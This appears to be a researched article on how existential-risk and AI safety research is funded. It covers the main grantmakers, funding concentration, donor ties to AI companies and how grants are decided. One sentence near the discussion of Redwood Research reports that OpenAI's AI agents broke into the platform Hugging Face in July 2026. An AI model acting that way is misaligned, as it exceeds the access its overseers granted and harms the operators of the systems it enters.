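# Who gets funded in existential-risk and longtermist research, and whether the choice should be open to scrutiny

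## What existential-risk research is and who has paid for it

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Researchers work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and on philosophical questions about how much the distant future should count. Some hold university posts, while many others work in independent institutes or live on personal grants. Since the mid-2010s a small number of wealthy donors have paid for much of this work and have mostly left the choice of people and projects to professional advisers.

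The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its founding definition. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, if the damage to its future were large and irreversible. A disaster from which people eventually recover does not qualify, however terrible. Bostrom calls such risks "endurable", which he says does not mean acceptable, and his examples are a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years.

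Other writers dispute Bostrom's definition. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, examines difficulties with the requirement that the harm affect every future generation. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's threshold is needlessly high, so that planet-wide mass suffering counts as a lesser matter if the species survives. The definition affects funding, because a grantmaker who adopts it has a reason to pass over good research on disasters that most people would survive. Many funders instead use the term "global catastrophic risks", a wider class that includes some of those disasters.

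Two of the ideas behind this funding are longtermism and effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time (Plant 2023, reviewing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*). The usual argument is that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that present choices can predictably affect how their lives go. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2017) defines effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others most, and of acting on the answer. This is broader than longtermism, since an effective altruist may conclude that malaria nets should take priority over the long-term future. A person can also worry about extinction without being a longtermist, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

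### Why the money is mostly private

Work that lowers the chance of human extinction benefits everybody a little, including people not yet born, who cannot pay or vote for it. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest grantmaker in the field, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes the general form of this argument. Companies at the frontier of AI or biotechnology collect the rewards of moving fast while the risks fall mainly on others, so competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. Governments face a milder version of the same problem, because even a large country gets only a small part of the worldwide benefit from research it funds, and each has some reason to wait for the others.

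This argument for philanthropy comes from a philanthropic adviser, and it gives reasons why states and companies might spend too little but no measure of the shortfall. Some public money does exist. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a grants platform, lists a joint programme of two American federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with awards of about $1.5 million to university-led teams working on AI interpretability, control and robustness. It also lists a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to which philanthropies and AI companies also contribute.

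Existential-risk research depends on private donors partly because of how those donors choose causes. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, pick causes by importance, tractability (whether money can achieve anything) and neglectedness (how few others are working on them), according to Forbes India. Donors who look for neglected causes will tend to enter fields where nobody else is paying, and so start out as the dominant funder.

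### From the first donors to the AI companies

Tuna was a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, and Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. According to Observer, in 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's fortune, and a year later they set up a foundation, Good Ventures. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to find overlooked causes instead of hiring a conventional grantmaking staff. That project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017.

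The early gifts for AI risk were modest and personal. Around 2015 the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in California, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety the same year. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Another technology founder, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, has funded grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. In a 2024 review, Open Philanthropy reported that it had about 110 staff and gave more than $750 million a year, nearly twice the level of two years before. That sum covers all its causes, and global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving.

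A second very large source appeared in February 2022 and was gone by the end of the year. The FTX Future Fund belonged to the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, and at its launch it planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, as Fortune (2022) reported. Its staff wanted to find out how to give away money at that scale, and they tried three methods side by side. The results to June 2022, which the FTX Future Fund (2022) published itself, came to 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

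- An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund accepted 69 of them, for about $26 million.
- More than 100 "regrantors", private individuals with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, made 168 grants worth about $31 million. Fund staff screened their choices, usually within 72 hours.
- The staff found 25 further projects themselves and gave them about $73 million.

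So a small team allocated more than half the money in 25 decisions. By subject, the largest category was effective altruism, with $34 million, ahead of biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and AI ($20 million). The fund had hoped the open call would bring in founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already in these fields or in the effective altruism community. The fund also supported university research, including a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, and his students and collaborators to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

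By September 2022 the fund had awarded $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's team resigned on the 10th. Fortune (2022) reported that they said in their open resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

Some grantees never received money they had planned their lives around. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found that they included researchers at leading universities and that a Cambridge student was among those who had dropped out. Other grantees had received their money and feared losing it. American bankruptcy law allows a court to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. In February 2023, according to MalaysiaNow's version of the same report (2023), FTX asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month and said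 it might sue those who refused. Some researchers tried to repay before anyone could order them to.

Effective Ventures, a charity that legally housed many of the movement's projects, also agreed to return roughly $26.8 million, as reported in Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. When it announced the settlement, it said it would spin off its projects to make effective altruism less centralised.

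The collapse had the opposite effect on funding, leaving many grantees with one obvious funder to apply to. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, and in its 2024 review it described a "sizable funding gap" in pandemic prevention and AI risk. Its own available assets fell by half in these years and then regained half of the loss, but it still raised the priority of global catastrophic risks.

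On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark its attempt to serve many donors instead of mainly one couple. It also turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can join. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that by November 2025. The two pooled funds it presented as models deal with lead poisoning and economic growth. They are evidence that other billionaires will follow its advice, but not yet that they will follow it on existential risk.

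Wealth from the AI companies themselves began to reach the field in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 by Manifund's count. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models and defence against biological and cyber attacks. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing capacity that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

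The older money also has ties to the AI industry. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and the couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million by late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. By default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate the shares they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Astralis Foundation, a newer grantmaker, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

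### The chain from donor to researcher

People in the field often use "the funder" to refer to several different parties. A donor is the person whose money is given away. A grantmaker selects or recommends the grants. Good Ventures holds and pays out most of the money that Tuna and Moskovitz give, while Coefficient Giving investigates possible grants and recommends nearly all of those that are made. An institute that receives a grant then uses it to hire researchers or award fellowships.

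The roles of donor and grantmaker overlap. According to the 2024 review, Open Philanthropy "recommends grants" and does not ultimately control what happens to the couple's fortune. But Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving as well as being one of its two main donors, and she meets its chief executive, Alexander Berger, every week. Berger says in the review that, in the earliest days, approval of a grant consisted of an email to Tuna. He says the staff later made many decisions alone, but by 2024 the couple had become more involved again, so some of those decisions once more reflected their views. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether a complaint about a grantmaker's judgement really concerns a donor's wishes.

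Money can also pass through more organisations before it reaches an individual. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people who want to move into the field. BlueDot now selects among that programme's applicants, but it relies partly on Coefficient Giving for funding, and Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from two donors. When an institute turns a researcher down, it may be because of the proposal or because someone two levels higher cut a budget.

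### Selection, gatekeeping and degrees of scrutiny

Funders normally reject most of the proposals they receive, including some good ones. The Future Fund's open call turned away 96 per cent of applicants. Weak proposals do not explain all of those rejections, since the fund paid for only 18 per cent of the applications that a first reviewer thought worth fairly close consideration. A smaller round in 2026, run by the project grantmaking.ai, funded 33 of 581 proposals, although its reviewers had endorsed 91.

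Gatekeeping is the use of control over who can work or be heard in a field on grounds other than the quality of the work. A critic who alleges it needs evidence of both the control and the grounds. If a field has ten independent funders, one of them can act unfairly without shutting anyone out. A dominant funder's refusal may end someone's career in the field even if the decision was fair.

Refusals on grounds of scope are hard to judge. An AI safety foundation can properly decline an excellent study of volcanoes, but limits on scope can also exclude a point of view. Researchers disagree about what an existential risk is, so a funder may decide that a project "does not fit" because of the very assumptions the project questions. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's paper *Democratising Risk* drew public attention to this worry. A refusal on grounds of scope is weak evidence of gatekeeping on its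 own, but it becomes stronger if the funder supports comparable work by people who share its outlook.

Calls for more "transparency" or "accountability" in this funding can mean four different things, and a funder may accept one while rejecting the next.

The mildest option is to publish who received each grant, how much they received, and what it was for. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants, but Manifund found that it omits some very large ones, including $160 million to Resolution, a new AI alignment non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026.

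Publishing reasons goes further than publishing a list of winners, which does not show why they won or why others lost. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, kept adding entries to its public database, but its last narrative report covered the period to March 2024. Publishing reasons for refusals is more delicate than publishing reasons for awards, because it exposes the people refused.

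A funder that debates its criteria in public has to answer objections to them as well as explain them. Something like this happened in the comments under Open Philanthropy's 2024 review. One reader pressed the organisation on how it divides money between humans and animals, and a staff member referred him to an earlier statement of its thinking. Another reader accused it of going back on a promised grant, then apologised when she found she had the order of events wrong, but she still objected to the field's reliance on one dominant donor.

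Giving outsiders a say in decisions is the most demanding of the four, and existing examples do it only partly. The Future Fund's regrantors could direct money, but the fund had picked them and could block their choices. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers invited nine outside organisations, only four of which they have named, to give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 contested proposals. The panel's advice is not binding, and the organisers later had to correct the impression, created by their own messages, that it could veto a grant.

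## How concentrated the money is

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the philanthropic money for AI safety that Manifund could count. That share falls to about 54 per cent in 2026 on Manifund's forecasts. Coefficient is more than doubling its giving, but the combined giving of the other grantmakers is growing faster.

The amounts below are Manifund's, in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026. A dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

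| Grantmaker | What it is | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Moskovitz, Tuna and other donors | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
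| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | – | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
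| BlueDot Impact | Training body that also makes grants | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Public grants platform | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. The "effective number of funders" does, and is calculated as one divided by the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares. It is 10 for ten funders of equal size and 1 for a single funder with all the money.

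For 2025, Coefficient's squared share is 0.522, and the squared shares of all the other funders add only 0.019. The effective number of funders is one divided by the total of 0.541, or 1.85, so the money was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had split it equally. For 2026, the squares add up to 0.330 and the effective number is 3.03. These results depend almost entirely on Coefficient's share. If every other funder in the 2025 column split into thousands of tiny ones, the effective number would rise only to 1.92.

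Concentration is therefore falling, but Coefficient's lead in dollars is growing. It gave $349 million more than the next-largest funder in 2025, and on these forecasts the gap will be $750 million in 2026.

### How far to trust the shares

The 2025 share holds up fairly well against Coefficient's own figures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure of $409 million is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for "GCR opportunities" ($85.0 million), meaning global catastrophic risks, which need not involve AI. Using $351 million instead gives Coefficient a share of 69 per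 cent and an effective number of 2.0.

The figures in the 2026 column are much less certain. Manifund's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the foundation has spoken only of finalising more than $130 million. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum across all its causes, including animal welfare. The Astralis figure is a year-end target from a job advertisement, which put the money already mobilised at a little over $60 million. Manifund bases its figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund on private communications, while Trace, its separate database, lists an estimate of $25 million.

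A more cautious version of the column would give the OpenAI Foundation $130 million, Astralis $60 million and the Tactical Opportunities Fund $25 million, and hold Longview at its 2025 level. Coefficient's share would then be 65 per cent and the effective number 2.3. Much of the apparent spread of money across new funders in 2026 is still a forecast.

Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks this overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Timing is another problem because Coefficient reports commitments, which can cover several years. Its $68 million commitment to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years.

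The table omits several funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which lists eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. Omissions of that size matter little, because Coefficient would still have had 61 per cent of the 2025 total if small unlisted funders had given another $100 million. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research, which could matter a great deal. Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety is therefore lower than its share of philanthropy, by an unknown amount. The philanthropic share is more relevant to a researcher outside the companies who is looking for a grant.

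Another estimate is hard to reconcile with any of these. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent. The comparison is rough, and the description of the $168 million does not mention grants for AI policy. But Coefficient's share clearly depends a good deal on what counts as AI safety. In the same article, Coefficient describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding.

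### Gaps in the public lists

In mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's two grant lists showed $286.9 million for the year so far. But Coefficient says it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August alone.

Three of the missing grants are known because Coefficient announced them elsewhere: the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Some grants may be missing because Coefficient publishes them late, since Manifund found that it adds back-dated grants and changes old entries. In one two-week period, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk list fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Outsiders who cannot find a grant do not know whether Coefficient is late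 in publishing it or has chosen not to.

Smaller grantmakers are often harder to follow. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database shows about 123 fewer grants and $4.9 million less than the fund's payout chart. BlueDot reported 1,181 small "rapid grants", but only 851 appeared in its browsable list. Trace estimates that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it began, but individual grants account for only 9 per cent of that. Coefficient publishes more than most, so critics can study its choices more closely than those of funders that publish almost nothing.

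### Counting donors instead of grantmakers

An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can try the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but much of its money now comes from the same donor, Moskovitz. The fund's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million in grants, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million (46 per cent). Earlier rounds did not combine funders in this way.

Moskovitz also backs Lightcone Commons, which the programmer and grantmaker Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. The launch post listed about $24 million in tentative funding, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others matched it. The first round has since grown to an expected $45 million, and the site no longer shows how much each main donor is giving.

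Counting these two sums as Moskovitz and Tuna's money changes the totals only slightly. If all of Coefficient Giving's AI money were also theirs, the couple would account for 56 per cent of expected 2026 giving, and the effective number would drop from 3.0 to 2.9. That somewhat overstates their share, because Coefficient also advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety. The recount matters more to an individual applicant, who may see three separate places to apply and not realise that the same fortune funds all three.

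Still, different people assess the applicant's proposal in the other two routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its own evaluators and the S-process, which turns their separate valuations into grants, and Lightcone Commons has its own panel. By contributing to both, Moskovitz has made decisions about proposals less concentrated than the funding.

Many donors can also rely on the same few advisers. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the available capital has to pass through "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". It says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have good reason to stress how much a job matters, but some people do have roles with more than one funder. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund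 and also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who founded the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. If ten new donors hired the same few people, a researcher whose ideas those people disliked would be no better off.

The largest donors' preferences also affect when money is spent. At the end of November 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures promised a further $3.5 billion for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster. The money is for a different cause, but it shows how much funding can depend on a decision by two people.

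### Biosecurity, nuclear risk and general research

Manifund's bulletin covers only AI safety, so its shares don't apply to research on other existential risks. Coefficient Giving reports that its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Without a total for the whole field, these amounts don't show Coefficient Giving's share of biosecurity funding.

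Even less data is available on funding for nuclear risk. Longview runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but publishes no separate figure for it. Funding for general existential-risk research is hard to isolate even within Coefficient. Its catastrophic-risk list contains 43 grants for 2025, and Manifund counts the full $85.0 million as AI safety. Some of that money may have paid for general existential-risk research, which would make the AI total too high.

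### Grantees that depend on one funder

Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source, such as Good Ventures. An institute with such a rule can accept at most about one dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. If it raises $2 million from other donors, it can take almost $2 million from Good Ventures. If a $500,000 donor then leaves, it must also give up nearly $500,000 of the Good Ventures money. Coefficient calls this an implicit match and presents it to new donors as a reason to give. It also makes smaller donors far more important to the institute than their donations alone would make them.

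Most of the field cannot follow the rule at the same time. If Coefficient provided 72 per cent of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, some grantees could get less than half their money from it only if others got well over half, or if they had income from governments, companies or sales. The same holds if Coefficient's share was 54 per cent.

The projects that Good Ventures leaves unfunded also show a lack of other funders. Coefficient says that it can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety projects that Good Ventures funds. Those projects are available partly because the couple prefer not to support certain kinds of work. Coefficient gives the example of some conservative groups that work on AI policy. The estimate comes from an appeal for money, and outsiders cannot check it. But if there were many other funders, they would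 presumably have funded such projects already.

For policy groups, who funds them matters as well as how much they receive. A conservative organisation gains credibility from having conservative donors, and a group working on European law gains it from having European donors. Extra money from Coefficient cannot provide that credibility.

A dominant funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient admits it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It says it is glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund, with roughly one full-time employee, was already making grants in that area.

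The field's journalism depends on this money too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article about the likely effects of new AI fortunes, discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Most of the largest donors' wealth has so far come from sources other than AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures. The couple's Anthropic stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, was equal to about 2 per cent of that combined total, and they own no part of OpenAI. Their wealth is not entirely separate from AI, because the fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

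Anthropic has since become far more valuable. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and it went public that autumn at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. If the non-profit that received the couple's stake still holds it, the stake is probably worth several times the 2025 estimate. The couple have not named that non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell who decides when to sell or where the proceeds go.

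Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price. They have not reserved the money for AI safety. But if they gave away a tenth of that sum each year, and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. A small part of the pledges could therefore end Coefficient's dominance, unless the founders used Coefficient as their adviser.

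Employees could add more, but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches their donations of shares. It also describes the company's plan to put 5 per cent of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The company would keep control of that money. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a wholly owned subsidiary whose shares cannot support lobbying or political donations.

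The founders are also separating their wealth from their power over the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they would together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters, under the prospectus that Reuters saw before the listing. A founder could give away most of their fortune and still help run the company whose safety the grantees study.

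Forecasts for the whole AI industry are larger and less certain. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that spending a tenth of this each year would come to around $40 billion for all causes. He also said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would end up handling, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

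Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes from these forecasts that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' share prices, which is worrying. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in after its own AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The example only partly supports her conclusion, because most of Coefficient's money has come from an older fortune. Her argument is stronger for the coming years. If AI shares fell sharply, the new donors would have less to give, and if the shares stayed high, those donors would have a personal stake in the companies their grantees assess.

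Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The personal and financial ties are documented, but they do not establish why Coefficient turned her group down. Berger rejects the description of Coefficient as "the Anthropic Foundation".

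In response to such doubts, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would pass on the shares from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, although it says it may choose other recipients in future. The foundation writes in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

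The policy covers companies in which Coefficient itself invests, not the shares its donors own. An Anthropic employee could ask Coefficient for advice, give generously to AI safety and still hold a large stake in Anthropic, none of which would go to the malaria charity.

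## How a grant is decided

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin when a staff member identifies a person or organisation that might use money well and arranges a conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides what follows into five stages, though some of its funds skip the first.

The investigator first writes a short note to senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time. Coefficient calls this stage "strong interest". A full investigation then usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Investigations of complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the work would achieve, what might go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks.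 Sometimes they ask for a different plan, with a narrower focus or money for another hire.

In practice, the decision is final at this point. Coefficient formally only recommends the grant to the body that pays it, but more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reached this point have gone through. In most of the exceptions, the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Proposals fail at the earlier stages, but Coefficient's description of the process doesn't include figures for them.

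### What the staff add, and what limits them

Staff can change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. A grantmaker who left Coefficient's AI governance team in 2026, after two and a half years, has described ways of doing this: asking for one part of the budget to grow and another to shrink, tying the second half of the money to milestones, or pushing the applicant to be more ambitious. In active grantmaking, the staff design a project themselves, based on the funder's view of what the field lacks, and then look for someone to carry it out. For example, a grantmaker might write a plan for an organisation that does not exist yet and pitch it to several possible founders.

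Open Philanthropy deliberately left a lot to the individual officer. Helen Toner, who managed its grants process, argued in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in 2016 that keeping decision-makers few makes more sophisticated grants possible. If many people have to understand the case for a grant, it will tend to rest on evidence that is easy to verify, and risky long-term work rarely has any. An update in March 2017 turned this into a "50/40/10 rule" for each programme officer's spending:

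- For at least 50 per cent of the money, senior staff had to understand and support the case for each grant.
- For up to 40 per cent more, they could remain unpersuaded, provided they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more.
- The officer could spend up to 10 per cent without meeting either test, subject to basic checks for risks to the organisation.

A programme officer with $20 million could therefore put $2 million into projects that senior staff could not imagine supporting. This gives unpopular ideas some protection, but only if an officer supports them.

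An older copy of the rule on Open Philanthropy's website has "Holden and Cari" (Karnofsky and Tuna) where the current text has "senior staff". So a donor's sense of what was plausible once helped set the boundary for 90 per cent of an officer's grants. Coefficient's current description still mentions discretionary money for some senior programme staff, but not the percentages.

Donors also rule out some projects entirely. The former Coefficient grantmaker says that funders sometimes have firm preferences against work the staff would like to support. The grantmaker had not found this a large problem personally, but says others had much more difficulty. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, a 2025 critique by someone who had helped several projects raise money, proposed that Open Philanthropy publish a list of the projects that its staff thought worth funding but Moskovitz did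 not want to fund. The reviewer accepted that Moskovitz need not pay for things he doesn't want to defend. A list would show other donors which projects they could fund instead and tell applicants whose objection had stopped them.

Staff time is another limit. The former grantmaker estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers, but spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. With 30 to 60 staff, Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025 works out at about $9 million to $19 million of grants per person. The 2026 forecast of $1.85 billion would raise that to between $31 million and $62 million.

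According to the same account, Coefficient regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or kept them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. The account is an appeal for more people to become grantmakers, and a shortage of grantmakers strengthens that appeal. It gives no count of the good proposals lost, so the size of the problem is unknown.

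### Who can apply

Many proposals are never judged on their merits. In 2024 Open Philanthropy said on its website that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for them, and might not reply. Coefficient's fund for biomedical research does accept unsolicited proposals by email, and typically supports 1 or 2 per cent of them.

Coefficient also runs open calls, but a funder can still decide in advance what applicants to an open call will propose. Coefficient's call on AI governance, as reproduced by the listings site Granted AI, accepted expressions of interest from anyone in universities, non-profits or industry, and from independent individuals. Coefficient listed the subjects it mainly wanted proposals on. Exceptional proposals on other subjects could be accepted if they were relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient later paused the call, partly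 to free its staff for active grantmaking.

Some programmes consider only researchers who have been nominated. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has too few people to evaluate more. Open Philanthropy provided the programme's $12 million. A researcher the nominators don't know cannot compete for that money, however good the proposal. FAR.AI has said it also plans public calls.

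According to *An Opinionated Review*, Longview Philanthropy had no application process in 2025. Replying to the criticism, a Longview grantmaker agreed that there was little public evidence of useful work and offered more information to people seriously considering gifts above $100,000. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets Longview use those funds for riskier or confidential projects.

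The table lists the funders whose entry rules are known, starting with the most open.

| Funder | Can anyone apply? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Evaluators may ignore subjects outside their interests |
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes, at any time | The project must concern advanced AI or its effects |
| Manifund | Yes | No guarantee that anyone with a budget will assess the project |
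| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organisations, and individuals with a sponsoring charity | The applicant normally needs a preliminary grant first |
| Coefficient Giving | During open calls | Staff find most grantees themselves |
| FAR.AI | No | An expert must nominate the researcher |
| Longview Philanthropy | No, as of 2025 | Staff choose what to consider |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees applicants a place in the main round only if they first receive a preliminary award called a "speculation grant". Trusted individuals, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, make these grants quickly from their own budgets. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, but this does not show how many applications went unevaluated because they lacked one. An evaluator can still bring an application without a speculation grant into the round, but the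 fund says this is rare.

Open calls for applications bring in projects from strangers, whom a funder will miss if it relies on active grantmaking through its own contacts. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs its successor, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. However, someone has to read the applications, and a funder that invites everyone may not read them carefully.

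### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does without a staff hierarchy. Several evaluators, whom it calls "recommenders", each get influence over part of the money, and they need not agree. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The funder, usually Tallinn, helps choose the evaluators.
2. The evaluators declare conflicts of interest and look through the applications.
3. For each applicant, every evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the applicant has already received. The curve can never rise.
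4. They discuss their disagreements and revise the curves.
5. The funder decides how far to rely on each evaluator, which in effect gives each a budget.
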